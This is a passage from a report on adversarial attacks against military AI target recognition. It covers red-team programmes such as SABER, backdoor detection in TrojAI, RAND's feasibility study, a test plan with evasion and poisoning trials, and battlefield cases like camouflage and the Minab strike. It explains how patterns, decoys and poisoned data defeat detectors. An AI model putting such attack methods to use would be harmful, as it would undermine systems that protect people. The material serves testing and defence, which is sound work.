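A printed pattern can confuse a camera without changing a vehicle's heat or radar echo, and metal reflectors that confuse a radar may be plainly visible to a camera. TNO's patterns also lost most of their effect when transferred between visible and thermal video. Combining sensors therefore seems a promising defence, but none of these experiments tested a combined system, and an adversary with access to both video feeds could prepare a pattern for each.

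The benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 80% of tanks, their errors are independent, and a pattern reduces the camera's detection rate to 20% without affecting the radar.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Tanks found without the pattern | Tanks found with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports a tank | 96% | 84% |
| Both sensors report a tank | 64% | 16% |

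Reporting a target when either sensor detects one keeps most tanks visible, but it nearly doubles the false alarms if the sensors raise different ones. Requiring both sensors to detect the target removes most false alarms, as any independent second look does, but an adversary can then hide a tank by defeating just one sensor.

A system could instead send every disagreement to a reviewer. If each sensor raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless objects, about 2% of those objects would cause a disagreement. In an area with 100,000 objects, the reviewer would have to check roughly 2,000 of them to catch the tanks that only one sensor had reported.

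## Government test programmes and red teams

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a fixed set of images and counted its errors. A military buyer also needs to know things like whether a reconnaissance drone will still report a tank when the tank's crew tries to hide it. That requires testing the whole system, including the aircraft, its sensors and the operator. In these tests, a red team plays the opponent and a blue team runs the system.

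A whole system can do better or worse than its detector. If a pattern on a tank lowers the detection rate to 20% per look, a drone that gets ten independent looks as it flies past has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of raising at least one alarm. But the looks may not be independent, and all ten may fail for the same reason. The operator may also dismiss a single alarm as a glitch. Adding a thermal camera may reveal the tank anyway, or the camera may raise so many false alarms that the operator stops trusting it.

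The opponent also knows less than most laboratory attackers. It cannot choose the drone's route, may never have seen the software, and usually does not learn whether its attempt worked.

### Earlier programmes and current tools

At Lincoln Laboratory, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested radar recognition against altered signals in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*. They simulated radar images of 715 objects with four simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders, and altered the received signal before forming each image. This is closer to what an opponent could do than changing finished pixels. They say several techniques, including training on altered signals, made the classifier more robust. They also noted that an opponent who tests a missile controls what the defender's radars record, and could therefore poison the defender's data without breaking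 into a computer.

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. At the time, researchers often tested their defences against attacks they had chosen themselves, so results were hard to compare. GARD paid for Armory, an open-source test bed that runs the same attacks against different defences. Armory's scenarios used stored data, so they measured the robustness of models more than that of complete weapons or drones.

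In IARPA's TrojAI programme, contestants received collections of trained models, some of them poisoned, and estimated the probability that each contained a backdoor. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the contestant gave to the right answer. Always answering 50% scores 0.69. The programme's target was half of that, which a contestant would reach by always giving the right answer a probability of 71%. That performance is useful for deciding which models to inspect, but far from enough to certify one as clean.

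The Pentagon's AI office now distributes test software through JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. One tool, DataEval, checks datasets for gaps and duplicates and compares training data with operational data. Another, NRTK, alters test images to imitate natural degradation such as blur or haze, and a third, HEART, runs evasion attacks. These tools make laboratory tests easier to repeat, but the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the mission. A newer project concerns model theft, which could give an opponent a good substitute on which to practise attacks. ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes software that runs theft attacks on models to find out which designs resist them best.

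Official guidance has developed more slowly than the tools. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) advised the US Air Force to add attacks on the AI component to its ordinary cybersecurity tests. The Pentagon issued a manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems in December 2024 and a guidebook for developmental tests in February 2025. In March 2025, Bastian still saw a large gap. Cybersecurity testing had six established phases, ending with an assessment in which testers act as the adversary, while AI red-teaming had none. The Pentagon also had no test range for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

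### What SABER tests

DARPA created SABER to fill this gap. Bastian, who manages the programme, wants to build an AI red team whose methods the rest of the Pentagon can adopt. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the team will assess autonomous ground and air systems that could be in service within one to three years. The agency also says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks are therefore largely unknown. The lack of demonstrations doesn't show that such attacks would fail.

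The programme has two exercises.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Blue team's goal | Cross rough terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Planned sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation sensor | Optical camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

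Only the drone exercise closely resembles target recognition. The ground vehicle classifies terrain and obstacles, and a pattern that slows it down may not affect a network that identifies tanks.

The red team combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. In the drone exercise, for example, interference could cut the link to the human pilot, forcing the drone to rely on its own software. The red team could then misdirect the drone by manipulating what its sensors record. Bastian's briefing claims that no earlier work had combined all four techniques.

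In SABER, an attack counts only if it makes the AI component fail. Jamming a drone until it crashes is outside the programme, although jamming may be used as a step toward deceiving its software. This rule keeps the results focused on weaknesses specific to AI, but it means they won't show whether a real opponent would do better by simply jamming the drone.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains how realistic the exercises should be:

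- The red team will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The last presumably means that it cannot even query the system.
- It has to consider several sensors at once.
- A person supervises the system, and the results will include that person's decisions.
- The exercises will test poisoned data, but there is no guarantee that the blue team will train on what the red team plants.
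- The red team will also vary how easy its attacks are to notice.

Comparing a red team's results with and without access to the network's weights could be especially informative. Protecting the weights is a good defence against an attack that works only with them, but gains little if the attack works nearly as well without them.

### How SABER scores the red team

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, R, as

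R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range. The three weights θ add up to 1. The red team scores higher if it does more damage, works faster or spends less.

Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres per hour and the red team slows it to 10, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, R is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The third experiment in each exercise should raise R by 20% over the first, in this case to 3.0. The red team could reach that by lowering both T and C to 0.25, even if the vehicle still averaged 10 kilometres per hour. A higher R doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful attack, so readers would need to see P separately.

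The formula also has a problem in the drone exercise. Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. If P were that rate, P would rise and R would fall as the attack became more effective. The formula works if P is instead the success rate under attack, which fits the slides' general definition.

### Awards and results

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. One, worth $3.9 million, went to BAE Systems (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). A second notice with the same date lists $4.7 million but does not name the recipient. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

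The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for finishing up. In each exercise, the red team runs experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. If the schedule began with the February contracts, the first two experiments on the ground vehicle were due by the end of August 2026, and the drone exercise will begin in March 2027.

No results from either exercise appear to be public as of October 2026. Participants need a secret-level clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so detailed results may never be released. Even if released, results from the first experiment would reveal little, because DARPA expected it mostly to measure baseline performance.

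### RAND's case that many attacks are impractical

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argue that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. In their view, an opponent needs too much knowledge, struggles to deliver the attack physically, and often has cheaper ways to hide. Their scenario has an opponent trying to hide a valuable vehicle from cameras, radar and radio interception while people review the detections.

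To study the value of knowledge, the RAND team attacked a small classifier that was 73% accurate on CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model still cut its accuracy by 55 percentage points, only 10 fewer than one who knew everything, so these results do not support the claim that an opponent needs much knowledge. The team suspects that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's substitute model turned out very similar to the real one. That may not happen with military images, where each side has its own sensors and vehicles, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder the attack would be.

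The field test is better evidence for RAND's conclusion. The team drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team placed printed patterns on the Jeep or beside its route. It had designed them with full knowledge of three detectors, and digital versions reduced detection on stored images to almost zero. The printed versions disrupted the detectors at low altitude, for instance by making them identify the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly, and they stopped working.

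The report gives no detection rates for the printed patterns, only example images and a description. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the plain Jeep as a building. The 30-metre limit is also specific to these patterns and this camera. In Woo and Lee's outdoor tests, a roof pattern still had an effect at about 60 metres.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND extrapolate from their test to high-flying surveillance aircraft and conclude that an opponent might need patterns the size of a football field. But a pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, and a long lens can capture as many from several kilometres away as an ordinary one does from 30 metres. The argument is stronger if the defender also analyses the image at a coarser scale, which blurs the pattern but leaves the vehicle visible. The RAND team recommends this, although having fewer pixels may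 make it harder to tell a tank from a truck.

They also calculate that a pattern effective on 99% of frames would still fail every 3.3 seconds on average in 30-frame-per-second video, assuming that errors in successive frames are independent. If the frames within each second succeed or fail together, the average gap between failures is 100 seconds, and a drone may have passed by then. A single correct frame is also of little use if the detector raises false alarms just as often.

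For radar, the team added simulated reflectors to vehicles in MSTAR images pasted into larger scenes. A reflector about 30 centimetres wide at the centre of each vehicle lowered a detector's mAP from 57 to 32, while reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with the centred reflector raised its mAP to 56. This shows that a defender can adapt to a known attack, but the retrained detector might not resist a different arrangement, such as one that Lemeire and colleagues calculated.

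The defender also has to notice an attack before adapting to it. RAND estimates that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, but does not estimate how long noticing the attack would take. A successfully hidden tank raises no alarm, so the defender may find out only after a loss.

The report's last argument is that an opponent will often prefer cruder methods. In a test on recorded voices, an AI-designed attack reduced a system's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while simply lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison somewhat favours the crude method, because the AI-designed attack targeted transcription software rather than speaker-identification software. The general point is still plausible for vehicles, since a crew with a camouflage net may see no reason to print a special pattern.

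### Replies to RAND

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in practice, but argues that an opponent with access to the computers can often attack the AI part of a system more easily by ordinary cyber means than with a mathematically designed input. RAND left out such digital attacks, reasoning that an opponent inside the network could do worse things than alter pixels. That is true of an opponent who wants immediate damage, but one who wants to keep a tank hidden for weeks may prefer a subtle change. SABER allows cyber access as a step toward deceiving the AI, so it could help settle this disagreement.

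RAND studied only hidden targets and left decoys, which require the least access, for later work. Its conclusion therefore applies to evasion and not to deception in general.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, offers some evidence about simpler deception. In a wargame on paper, a blue team designed defences for a swarm of drones guarding a base, and a red team with incomplete knowledge of the system devised 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them. Three succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

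In one successful attack, the red team created ambiguous signals that drew a drone away from the real intruders, because the drone automatically investigated anything unclear. Disguising the intruders as friendly troops failed because the blue team's forces carried identification tags. The researchers could not determine from the exercise whether special patterns would hide people from the drones, and concluded that this needed practical testing. Nobody flew a drone, so the successes are judgements about a design. Still, they suggest that an opponent may gain more from exploiting how a drone behaves than from fooling its classifier directly.

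RAND takes attacks on AI more seriously in a more recent study for the British Foreign Office, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which examines how such attacks could affect relations between states. RAND concludes that they may favour the attacker, and that commanders may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. It bases these conclusions on five scenarios, which identify possible consequences but do not show that an attack would work in the field.

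Both sides could accept that the system around the model matters. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organizations can often manage the risk through the design of the larger system instead of making the model robust. RAND also recommends combining sensors, but warns against a simple majority vote among them. It cites the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time. Adding sensors did not help, because the software failed to combine their observations over time.

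### A test plan for one detector

Suppose a developer offers a drone that uses an optical and a thermal camera to detect tanks and alert an operator. The buyer wants it to detect more than 80% of tanks and mistake fewer than 0.5% of harmless objects for tanks. A real buyer would set these thresholds according to the mission.

Testers count each encounter, meaning one flight past one vehicle, as a single trial because frames from the same flight share most of their errors. The detector succeeds if it alerts the operator in time to act. The developer finalizes the software and sets the alarm threshold before the test, and never sees the test data.

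| Test slice | Conditions | Encounters | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Summer daylight, terrain like that in the training library | 200 tanks | At most 30 missed |
| Weather | Snow, rain and dusk | 200 tanks | At most 30 missed |
| New views | Steep angles at sites missing from the library | 200 tanks | At most 30 missed |
| Partly hidden | Trees or buildings covering a quarter to half of the tank | 200 tanks | At most 30 missed |
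| Harmless objects | Cars, trucks and farm machinery at many sites | 3,000 objects | At most 8 false tank alarms |
| Unknown vehicles | Military types missing from the library | 100 vehicles | At most 13 reported as known types |

The limit of 30 misses allows for bad luck. A detector that finds 80% of tanks would miss 40 of 200 on average and has about a 4% chance of missing 30 or fewer. One that finds 90% passes each slice about 99% of the time, and all four about 96% of the time. With 100 tanks per slice, the limit would have to be 13, and the 90% detector would pass all four slices 59% of the time. The limit of 8 false alarms follows the same logic as the 3/n rule but doesn't require zero false alarms.

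These calculations assume independent encounters. If the testers make m flights at each site, and results at the same site have a correlation of ρ, then n encounters count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 200 encounters count as 105 when the testers make ten flights at each of 20 sites, and as 182 when they make two flights at each of 100 sites. The testers should therefore spend their budget on more sites rather than more flights at each site.

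Next, a red team tries to hide the tanks. At each of 200 sites, the drone flies past a plain tank, one with a random pattern, one with an ordinary camouflage net and one with the red team's design, in random order. The random pattern shows how much of the effect comes from just covering the tank. Comparing the red team's design with the net tests RAND's claim directly, because a specially designed pattern is a serious new threat only if it hides the tank better than the nets crews already use.

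The testers repeat this at four levels of knowledge. The loss is the drop in detection rate compared with the plain tank. The limits apply to the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss.

| Level | What the red team receives | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-box | Public information about the drone | 10 points |
| Black-box | A copy whose alarms it can observe | 15 points |
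| Gray-box | Also the architecture and the public model the developer started from | 20 points |
| White-box | Also the weights and training images | No limit, used to find weaknesses |

Suppose that at 24 of the 200 sites, the detector finds only the plain tank, and at 4 it finds only the altered one. The loss is (24 − 4)/200, or 10 points. Its standard error is √(24 + 4 − 20²/200)/200, or about 2.5 points, which puts the upper limit at 14 points. The detector would pass at the black-box level but fail at the hidden-box level, where a stricter limit makes sense because any opponent could attempt such an attack.

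Poisoning needs its own test because each training run counts as one trial. An independent team plants altered images in a copy of the training library, and the developer then checks the data and trains as usual. The testers record how many altered images the checks catch, then compare how well the trained model detects targets with and without the trigger. If ten separate runs produce no working backdoor, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

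Finally, operators use the complete system without knowing which encounters are attacks. The testers add 100 decoys and record both the detector's alarms and the operators' final reports. The system passes if the final reports list no more than 13 decoys as tanks and include at least 170 of the 200 real tanks. Without the second condition, the system could pass if operators rejected every alarm.

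The plan is expensive because it requires so many encounters. At 30 per day, a seven-day exercise like SABER's would produce 210, barely enough for one slice. The testers could cover most of the natural conditions with recorded flights and reserve the live exercise for attacks and operators. They should also report every slice separately, since good results in summer could hide a failure in snow if the two were averaged. If the detector fails only in snow, the buyer could approve it for summer use and collect winter images before testing it again.

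## Reports from systems in use

Armed forces that use recognition software can see how it performs in war, but they publish little about it. The public evidence is mostly officials' remarks, news reports that rely on unnamed sources, and outside analyses of strikes. These reports cover real weather and real opponents, which most experiments lack. But they rarely give the number of objects the software examined, so readers can seldom calculate a failure rate from the known failures.

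### The Air Force classifier

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test in which an experimental program for recognizing missiles failed after a change of sensor. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him as saying that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

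The 90% in the headline is the software's own confidence, not an earlier test result. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". That confidence exceeded its actual accuracy by about 65 percentage points. The article says the program had performed well under its original conditions but gives no accuracy figure for them, so readers cannot tell how far its accuracy fell.

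If 90% was the average confidence over all answers, showing operators only answers with a confidence of 50% or higher would not have helped much. Even if the program was 100% confident in every right answer, its confidence in wrong answers must have averaged about 87%. At least 73% of the wrong answers would then have met the 50% threshold and reached the operator.

The first sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and the second looked for multiple missiles from almost directly above. The failure could therefore have come from the change in angle, sensor or number of missiles. Shaya's radar experiments, in which accuracy fell to 22% at the widest angle gap, suggest that the angle alone could have caused a drop this large. But those networks had to distinguish 40 vehicle types, so the similar percentages are a coincidence.

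It is also unclear what "accurate" meant when an image showed several missiles. If the program found each missile with a probability of 63%, it would find all the missiles in only 25% of images showing three (0.63³ = 0.25). The reported accuracy would then depend on whether evaluators counted individual missiles or fully correct images.

Simpson blamed the training data and found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. The article explains that a military may have plenty of overhead pictures of an object and very few from other angles, because nobody had needed them before.

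### Project Maven's figures

More people have used Project Maven than any experimental classifier, but its published accuracy figures are old and vague. The name "Maven" also refers to more than one thing. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Maven Smart System as a product of the project. Palantir, a data-analytics company, built this planning platform, which combines information from many sources. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs NGA Maven, which analyses images. The accuracy figures measure image recognition and are weak evidence about the platform as a whole.

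*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Project Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. When the software first reached US special forces in Somalia in 2017, they found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

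By 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year and Military Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These conditions also make it harder for people to identify objects, but Military Times gives no figure for analysts in them, so comparing 30% with 84% may overstate the software's disadvantage.

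These percentages also exclude false alarms and the time spent on each image. Software that is worse than an analyst can still help if it makes different mistakes. If an analyst misses 16 of 100 vehicles and the software finds 60% of vehicles whether or not the analyst saw them, it will find about 10 of the 16. The person in the bushes was a real example of this. But if fog hides a truck from both the analyst and the software, there would be fewer such gains in the conditions where they matter most.

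Newer official claims are mostly about speed. In 2025, the NGA's director said an Army team of 20 had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war (Breaking Defense, 2025). If the team's output was the same, each person handled 100 times as much work, but the comparison doesn't show how many targets they identified correctly. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed" human performance as one of the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no numbers or test conditions.

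No newer accuracy percentage seems to be public, but in March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary made Maven a programme of record and told all the armed services to adopt it by September.

Distribution shift appears to have remained a problem even with large training sets. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, far more than most researchers of military vehicles have. The algorithms still struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. GZERO Media (2026) also summarizes Manson as reporting that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

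### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

Snow changes a vehicle's appearance, and crews can also change it deliberately. In June 2026, photographs showed Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes. RFE/RL links the stripes to a Ukrainian drone campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of the drones are US-made Hornets, which reportedly cost $6,000 each. An operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it without further steering.

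Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with a class. Green paint and the Russian "Z" symbol would be obvious cues for a military truck, but the stripes could weaken the match if the detector wasn't trained on them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, also expects the paint to make the trucks unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

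This is a distribution shift that the opponent creates deliberately. It is much easier to carry out than the evasion attacks in most laboratory studies, because the painter needs no calculations or access to the detector. It is also less certain to work, since even carefully designed patterns had uneven effects in the outdoor trials.

Making the detector ignore paint and rely on shape could put civilian drivers at risk. The trucks in question share their roads with civilian traffic, and a military truck may have much the same shape as a civilian one, so paint may be one of the few visible differences. De Cubber warns that a targeting system must stay narrow, so that a detector trained on military buses does not also accept school buses.

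Humphreys points out that people see through the disguise easily. To an operator watching the raw video, zebra stripes may even mark a truck as military. The paint is most likely to help where software determines which objects the operator notices, or where a drone has to recognize its target without an operator. RFE/RL reports that some experts believe the Hornet can find and strike targets by itself. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, says a human always authorizes the strike.

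The tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of valuable aircraft in 2023 may have had a similar purpose. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tyres on its wings. Tyres break up the plane's outline and cover normally smooth surfaces, so a missile that compares its sensor images with stored images of aircraft could fail to recognize the plane. Moore named no model and gave no failure rate, and her remark is not evidence that any missile missed an aircraft because of the tyres.

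### An estimate from a Ukrainian developer

Ordinary camouflage may matter more than stripes. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. He considers the technology effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. This fits RAND's argument that an opponent can often hide well enough with crude methods.

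Matviyuk has direct experience, and a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own product. But his figure is an impression rather than a measurement. He did not say how many targets it covers or how often the software captures uncovered vehicles. If it captured 45% of camouflaged vehicles and 50% of uncovered ones, camouflage would explain very little of the failure, but if it captured 95% of uncovered ones, camouflage would explain nearly all of it.

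"Capture" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the software finds a vehicle in the picture, or that it keeps tracking one the operator has already chosen. Netting and branches could disrupt either. Military Times presents the Pentagon's figures for Maven as support for Matviyuk's estimate, but the drop from 60% to below 30% concerned weather and visibility, not camouflage.

### How long a disguise lasts

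Humphreys expects retraining a classifier to work against new paint, but only until the pattern changes. He estimates that the classifier would need thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could paint something else. They may already be doing so, as a later photograph shows a truck covered in black-and-white swirls. Brave1's spokesman said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but he would not discuss specifics.

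The side that adapts faster has the advantage. Suppose the developer needs ten days to notice a new pattern, collect and label images, retrain the model and update the drones. If the Russians repaint their trucks every 30 days, the paint can protect them for at most a third of the time. If they repaint every ten days, each update arrives just as the pattern changes again. Repainting hundreds of trucks is slow, though, and while old and new patterns are mixed, many trucks would still have patterns the detector has been trained to recognize.

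The developer may not need thousands of images. Fokkinga's detector scored well with 24 photographs per vehicle type, although a drone's view from above is harder. The developer can also paint simulated trucks in many random patterns and train on them before the Russians use any of those patterns. Each pattern the detector learns should make it rely a little less on paint. Relying less on paint would slow the cycle, but it would bring back De Cubber's problem of telling military trucks from civilian ones.

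There is no reliable data on how well these disguises work. Strike videos cannot provide it because they show the painted trucks that drones hit but not the ones they ignored. A useful comparison would count painted and plain trucks on the same road in the same weeks and record how often the software flagged each kind. Ukraine may well have the video to do this, but if it published the result, Russia would learn which patterns to keep.

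### Mannequins and decoy drones

In November 2026, Russian forces began setting up false firing positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. They placed mannequins in uniforms and helmets on pickup trucks, beside mock machine guns. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* repeats a Moscow Times account based on Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels. The positions imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones to protect supply convoys. Other mannequins sit in small shelters and dugouts beside the highways.

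UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, considers it likely that the mannequins are meant to fool drones with machine vision, but says there is no reliable data on whether they work. A drone might attack a mannequin instead of a truck, or an operator might avoid a road that seems well defended, which would not require a classifier to make a mistake. A mannequin can also fool a person, but it gives off no body heat, so a thermal camera might reveal it to both a person and a classifier.

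Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should design decoys to deceive the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as enemy commanders. He served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys. In his main example, a fake radio call drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker and into a drone's view. The call deceived people, and Maurin says that a similar effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he has observed.

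His evidence is better for airborne decoys. Russia mixes armed drones with cheap foam and wooden decoys that carry a lens to strengthen their radar echo, so air defences may mistake them for armed drones. According to media reports, decoys make up about half of the swarms and cost less than $10,000 each. A defender that shoots one down with a $300,000 interceptor spends at least 30 times what the decoy cost. With Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drone, the defender may spend less than the decoy cost.

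The price comparison does not measure how often software mistakes a decoy for an armed drone, because a defender may shoot at a suspected decoy rather than risk letting an armed drone through. Maurin expects a decoy to work best when it is new to the opponent, since a classifier can learn to recognize it from confirmed examples. He also suggests that even a decoy the system rejects can take up an analyst's time.

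### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

Public evidence suggests that the school was struck because of an outdated record, not a classifier error. A database still described the site as a military facility years after it had become a school. Many people suspected AI at first because the US military was using the Maven Smart System to prepare its strikes, but even a perfect vehicle classifier would not have corrected the record.

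The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own website.

In March, officials mostly blamed people for the school strike in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that people familiar with a preliminary inquiry thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the fullest version of this account.

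Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, said the base was a fixed target. It was probably on a list that people in the US had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have checked the list in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Much of this describes common practice, so it is weaker evidence of what happened in this case.

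Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed the school. That may be true if someone had told the software to look, but noticing the change was only part of the problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed it in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

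Later accounts of the full Pentagon inquiry added reliance on AI to the causes. Some military personnel expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarized by The New Indian Express. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a few days. If they had three days, a single team working around the clock would have had about four minutes per target, which would have made it tempting to trust the software.

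Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg reports that the company has since developed functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that the earlier version did not do this, or did not do it well enough, though it isn't an admission of fault.

The two accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, and others may then have trusted a system that started from that record. Such overreliance is a failure to check, which can happen even if the software works as intended. "AI" is also a broad term here. Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which Military Times says ranked targets, whereas officials told The New York Times that it does not directly create them. Neither ranking nor creating targets is target recognition in the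 sense of finding a vehicle in an image.

Several layers of human review missed the error because they all relied on the same wrong record. Five reviewers who each had an independent 50% chance of catching it would all miss it only about 3% of the time, but five who trusted one database could be little better than a single reviewer. The CENTCOM team responsible for preventing civilian harm might have taken a fresh look, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and it did not review the site, according to Bloomberg's sources.

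| Claim about Minab | Public basis |
|---|---|
| The site had visibly become a school years earlier | Satellite images and the school's website |
| The target record was out of date | Unnamed officials describing the inquiry |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | News reports about the inquiry |
| Some personnel relied on Maven to find such errors | Unnamed officials describing the inquiry |
| A classifier mistook the school for a military object | No public evidence |

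The Pentagon had not published any of the full inquiry's findings by mid-October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes the head of CENTCOM as saying in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Egypt Independent reports lawmakers' claims that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held it since. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still under way. Until the report appears, outsiders cannot check how much the reliance on AI contributed or which software it involved.

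### A vehicle near Barisha

A correct detection can also contribute to civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

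The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine who was inside. This case would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy, perhaps an impressive one, because people had overlooked the vehicle.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried to measure whether Maven changed the harm to civilians, using records from Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties. The analysis compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

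| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

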